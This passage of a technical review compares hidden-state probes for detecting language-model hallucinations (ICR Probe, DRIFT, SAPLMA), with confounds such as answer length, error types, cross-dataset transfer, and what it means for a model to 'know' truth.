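| HaluEval | 0.724 | 0.760 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.711 | 0.763 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.770 | 0.798 |
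| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.765 | 0.733 |

With Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 included, the ICR Probe wins 10 of 12 comparisons. SAPLMA's two wins are both on TriviaQA.

The evidence supports the detector better than it supports the explanation in terms of attention and stored knowledge. In an ablation on Gemma-2, Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention scores with a uniform distribution, so the detection score measured only how evenly the update spread across the context tokens, without comparing it to attention. AUROCs fell from 0.80–0.84 to 0.77–0.80. Most of the signal therefore remains without the comparison that was meant to separate attention from stored knowledge.

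Zhang and colleagues' word-by-word examples raise a similar doubt. In one, a model answered "18.5 hectares" when asked for an area whose correct value was 100 hectares. The probe gave "hectares" a 0.04 probability of being correct, which Zhang and colleagues count as a success. But "hectares" was the right unit, and the probe gave the digit "8", which was part of the wrong number, a 0.99 probability of being correct.

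The probe also scores lower on datasets it was not trained on. For Llama-3, probes trained on the other three datasets scored 0.57 to 0.63 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.73 for one trained on TriviaQA. Zhang and colleagues compared this loss across methods on Gemma-2, where the average drop was 8.6 percent for the ICR Probe and 10.2 percent for SAPLMA.

The ICR Probe uses every layer as well as the attention scores, while SAPLMA uses one layer. The ICR Probe's advantage could come from the extra layers, so the comparison can't show that change is more informative than the hidden states themselves. Testing this would require a classifier that uses the same layers without the subtraction.

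### DRIFT and the test without differences

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran a test of this kind on their detector, DRIFT. DRIFT takes the hidden states at 60, 70, 80 and 85 percent of the model's depth and averages each over the answer's tokens. For each of the six pairs of layers, it records the difference vector, the cosine similarity and the distance. In Llama-3.3-70B, where a hidden state has 8,192 entries, this gives 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 numbers per answer. DRIFT fits a logistic regression to these numbers.

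The ablation, DRIFT-concat, trains the same kind of classifier on the averaged states from different layers, placed end to end, without the differences, cosines and distances. According to the paper's description, it uses only the first three of the four layers, which if anything should put it at a disadvantage. The table gives mean AUROCs over twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

| Detector | What it uses | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
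|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Differences between layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat | The states themselves | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA | The state at one layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |

On TruthfulQA, the undifferenced states did better in all twelve models. The largest gap was 0.146, for Qwen3-32B, but the mean gap across the other eleven models was still 0.04. On HaluBench, the undifferenced states did better in eight models, worse in three and equally well in one, and most of the differences were tiny.

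Simple algebra explains why taking differences adds so little here. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. For a difference between layers *a* and *b*, with weights *w*, this gives

*w* · (*hb* − *ha*) = *w* · *hb* − *w* · *ha*

A linear classifier that receives the states of both layers can learn anything it could learn from their difference, by giving one state the weights *w* and the other −*w*. The reverse isn't true, because subtraction removes whatever the layers have in common. For example, a direction that marks true answers equally strongly at 60 and 80 percent of the depth disappears from the difference. Half of DRIFT's difference vectors are also redundant, since the change from the first layer to the third is the sum of the changes from the first to the second and from the second to the third. The six cosines and six distances are the only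 features that a linear classifier couldn't build from the states.

The TruthfulQA results suggest that taking differences between layers removed more useful signal than noise. Differences could have helped, for example by cancelling features of the topic that are the same at every layer, because removing irrelevant variation can matter more than keeping all the information when training data is limited.

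The choice of layer matters much more. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe on a single layer scored 0.741 on HaluBench at 20 percent of the model's depth, 0.862 at 60 percent and 0.898 at 85 percent. Full DRIFT scored 0.915, so a probe on a single layer near the top of the model achieves nearly all of DRIFT's performance without measuring change between layers.

These scores also depend on who wrote the answers. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval falls from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model generates them itself. But DRIFT and its ablation were compared on the same answers, so the comparison is still evidence about what the subtraction contributes. For a trained linear detector, there is no good evidence that layer-to-layer change carries more information about hallucination than the states do. Change is more useful for compressing the states. CoE reduces a chain of states to one number and needs no training, and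 the ICR Probe uses only one number per layer.

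## Checking whether the difference reflects truth

A measure can separate correct from hallucinated answers without reflecting whether they are true. If the false answers in a dataset tend to be longer, any trace of length in the hidden states will separate the two groups. This applies to both the question-to-answer change that Duan and colleagues measured and the layer-to-layer change that later detectors use. Researchers can check for it by testing whether simple properties of the text also separate the groups, having the model write its own answers, analyzing different kinds of error separately, and testing on other data.

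### Answer length

Six of the nine main awareness scores come from HaluEval, where a difference between correct and hallucinated answers could reflect length rather than truth. On its question-answering data, a rule that calls every answer longer than 27 characters hallucinated is right 93.3 percent of the time, without using the question or any facts. It works because the right answers are often just a name or a number, while the wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote usually run longer.

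Answer length could shift the last-layer state in several ways, any of which could change its cosine with the question state, whether or not the answer is true. The model might predict a full stop or more words after a bare "two", and a line break after a finished sentence. The last token also tends to differ, and in a longer answer it can attend to more answer text besides the question.

Duan and colleagues report no control for length, so part of each HaluEval score could be a length effect. The answers are the same with and without the reference passage, so length could explain the Chat model's reversed sign only if it affected the state differently in the two conditions. Computing the score only for pairs of answers of similar length, or for the few pairs in which the hallucinated answer is shorter, would help to show whether length contributes to it.

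Length also predicts errors in answers that models write themselves. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had two models answer questions from three datasets, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. They compared length with established detectors, including Eigenscore, which measures how much the hidden states vary across several answers to the same question, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. These are the mean AUROCs:

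| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its success may come from tracking length. None of these detectors is a trained probe, but a probe could easily learn to use length too.

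In generated answers, however, length may be partly a cause of error. When Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, 69.7 percent were correct, compared with 60.4 percent when they asked for long ones. A longer answer makes more claims that can be wrong, so a detector that picks up length is using real but crude evidence of error. This doesn't apply to HaluEval, where the difference in length comes from how people and ChatGPT wrote the dataset. The long answers that Janiak and colleagues collected would also make a good test set, because the correct and incorrect ones had almost exactly the same average length. A detector that relied on length should do much worse on them.

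### Supplied and generated answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a probe that is close to the 2024 measure. It takes the hidden states just before and just after the answer and gives a logistic regression their difference, cosine similarity and distance. Unlike the awareness score, it learns from labelled answers, and it reads several upper layers instead of the last one. They also built a text-only baseline that measures how many words the hallucinated and reference answers share, with more weight on rare words. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

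| Dataset | Before-and-after probe | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Legal questions | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| HaluBench | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The probe is perfect on HaluEval, but the baseline nearly matches it without access to the model. On TruthfulQA, the baseline does slightly better than the probe. Neither result gives much reason to think the change in state carries information beyond the wording of the answers.

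One weakness of the comparison is that the baseline uses both answers, which no practical detector could do, so its 0.98 may overstate how much the wording of a single answer reveals. The 27-character rule is better evidence on this point because it uses one answer at a time. Another weakness is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe prompts that contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer, so the state "before" the answer would already reflect the answer text. They give this as their reason for distrusting the probe's perfect scores. Duan and colleagues put each answer in a separate input, so their measure could not have benefited in this way.

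Some of the figures also conflict with the text. A method based on how much hidden states vary across ten answers scores 0.78 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, but the authors write that no method exceeds 0.57 there. They also say the before-and-after probe needs supplied pairs of answers, yet they report 0.97 for it on HaluBench, which they describe as freely generated. If that figure is right, its 0.20 lead over the text baseline is the best result for this kind of measure, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

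A more direct test is to have the model write the answers itself, which lowered DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most of the original score came from how the dataset supplies its answers. That is plausible, but the test both removed the difference in wording and replaced ChatGPT's errors with the model's own, which may be harder to detect because the model assigned them high probability. Giving the model another system's answers, matched to its own in style and length, would separate the two explanations. Either way, 0.62 is the more relevant figure for catching a model's own hallucinations.

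HaluBench and RAGTruth may not add much evidence about whether the difference reflects truth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat both as tests on generated answers, but both are labelled datasets from 2024, and some of the tested models are newer. Those models were probably reading answers that other systems had written.

### Associated and detached errors

Some of a model's own errors may be much easier to detect than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes associated errors, which draw on a real association with the subject, from errors that are detached from the subject. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong but draws on a real association between Obama and Chicago. If the model has no information about a person, it might produce a city that has no connection with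 them.

They gave 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they stopped the model from attending to the person's name and measured how much its predicted probabilities changed. They labelled the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "detached" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 detached errors.

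They then tested how well various detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Detector | Detached errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's last-layer state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the hidden states of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

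Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has stored, not whether the result is true. The page views support this because they detect detached errors nearly as well as the probes do, without any information from the model. Much of the 0.93 could therefore come from how well known the person is.

However, 0.69 is still above chance, with a 95 percent interval of 0.66 to 0.72. Page views and answer probability do no better than guessing on the same errors, so the hidden state must contain information that these measures lack. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states. The version that Cheang and colleagues (2026) published in the *Findings* of the ACL conference says only that the states "primarily" reflect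 recall, which fits the data better.

But the 0.69 may not reflect truth either. Because of how the labels work, every associated error depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does. Suppose that half of the correct answers fall below that average and the other half look just like associated errors. A detector that measured only dependence on the name would always rank an associated error above a correct answer from the lower half, and would do so half the time for one from the upper half, giving an AUROC of 0.75. A probe could therefore reach 0.69 by detecting this dependence alone. Matching correct answers and errors on how much they depend on the name would rule this out.

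The result also covers only four kinds of fact about people and two models without chat training. It still matters for the 2024 study, because Duan and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not distinguish between types of hallucination. Many of the false answers in TruthfulQA repeat common misconceptions, which probably resemble associated errors more than detached ones.

### Transfer to other data and tasks

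A probe that has learned to recognise truth in general should also work on questions unlike those in its training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The 30 AUROCs average 0.50, which is what guessing would give. The highest is 0.725, for a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, and no other is above 0.61. Some are far below chance, such as 0.307 for a probe trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench.

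These figures warrant some caution. In the same table, DRIFT scores only 0.64 when trained and tested on HaluEval, compared with 0.96 in the main results. The paper does not explain the gap, but the transfer test may have used a weaker version of the detector. The paper also describes transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench as staying within the same type of data, although it classifies one as supplied and the other as generated.

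Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, ran a cleaner test on Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the 2024 study. They used the single-layer probe SAPLMA on true and false statements built from templates, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". On topics left out of its training, the probe was right 83 percent of the time at layer 16 and 73 percent at the last layer. The awareness score relies on the last layer, which may therefore not be the best one to use. When they chose false statements that were plausible according to Llama's own predictions, accuracy at layer 16 was still 77 percent.

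Probes were much less accurate on the model's own answers. Those trained and tested on Llama's answers to trivia questions were only 56 to 59 percent accurate, and adjusting the threshold did not help. A change of task can't explain the poor result, because the probes had also trained on Llama's answers to trivia questions, taken from other quiz websites.

On an ordinary mix of questions, a probe can score well just by recognising which ones the model usually gets wrong. Servedio and colleagues removed most of that advantage by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. This makes their test a stricter check of whether the hidden state reflects the truth of a particular answer, but a poor guide to how the probe would perform in normal use.

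The strongest case that models do carry information about truth comes from Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let four models answer freely on ten datasets and trained probes at different tokens. The probes worked best at the words that give the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, these are some of the AUROCs:

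| Detector | Trivia questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The models wrote these answers themselves, so the wording of a dataset's supplied answers can't explain the results. The probe also does much better than the token scores, which suggests that it isn't just measuring the model's confidence in its words. Token position matters for the weak results elsewhere, too, since SAPLMA reads the last token, where Orgad and colleagues also found a weaker signal, and the awareness score uses the end of the answer.

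A probe at the end of the question already does fairly well, so some of the signal must be about the question rather than the answer. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question, including those on which the model was usually wrong but occasionally right. Because all 30 answers respond to the same question, its difficulty can't explain why the probe rated one above another. The probe might still rely on differences in the answers' length or form, but this is the best evidence so far that hidden states contain information about whether a specific answer is correct.

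That information seems to be tied to particular skills. When Orgad and colleagues moved probes between datasets, most did no better than a method that used only token scores. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another or between tests of common sense. The raw transfer scores are inflated because the researchers counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. This makes sense for testing whether two datasets share a direction, but someone using the detector on new data would not know to reverse it.

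Their probes were also better at identifying questions to which a model gave many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90) than questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This fits with the difficulty of detecting associated errors, since both involve answers that the model strongly favours.

### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a model to "know" something. It can mean that a researcher can decode the information from the model's states, that the model uses the information when it answers, or that the model can report it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

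Most of the results above concern decoding. The awareness scores show that supplied answers produce different hidden states, but length and wording could account for some of that difference. The experiment with 30 answers is much stronger evidence that researchers can decode correctness itself. The results on associated errors suggest that correctness is harder to decode for some mistakes than for others, and the transfer results suggest that probes often learn something specific to one task. The probes in all of these experiments also rely on labelled examples, so their success doesn't show that the model already separates its answers into true and false.

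Showing that a model uses the information requires an intervention. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to a person's name and showed that Llama uses what it has stored about that person, both in correct answers and in associated errors. They did not show that it uses any assessment of truth. The steering experiments test this more directly, with mixed results. In the 30-answer experiment, the model kept producing wrong answers to questions for which the probe could pick out a right one, which suggests that models often fail to use what a probe can decode.

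Further training can teach a model to act on some of these differences. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made detached errors, while keeping its correct answers. It then refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28 percent of questions on which it had made associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent it refused among those it had answered correctly, so the training gave it no useful ability to tell when to refuse for associated errors.

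The simplest way to test whether a model can report if an answer is true is to ask it. Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct whether its own answers were true and used the probability it gave to "true" as a detector. At best, this scored 0.74 on trivia and 0.60 on mathematics, well below the probe's 0.85 and 0.92. Prompting a model to judge the template statements that Servedio and colleagues used gave 54 to 56 percent accuracy, compared with 83 percent for the best probe. Better prompts might narrow these gaps. Duan and colleagues describe their result as awareness, which suggests a model could report it, but they never asked the models whether the answers were true.
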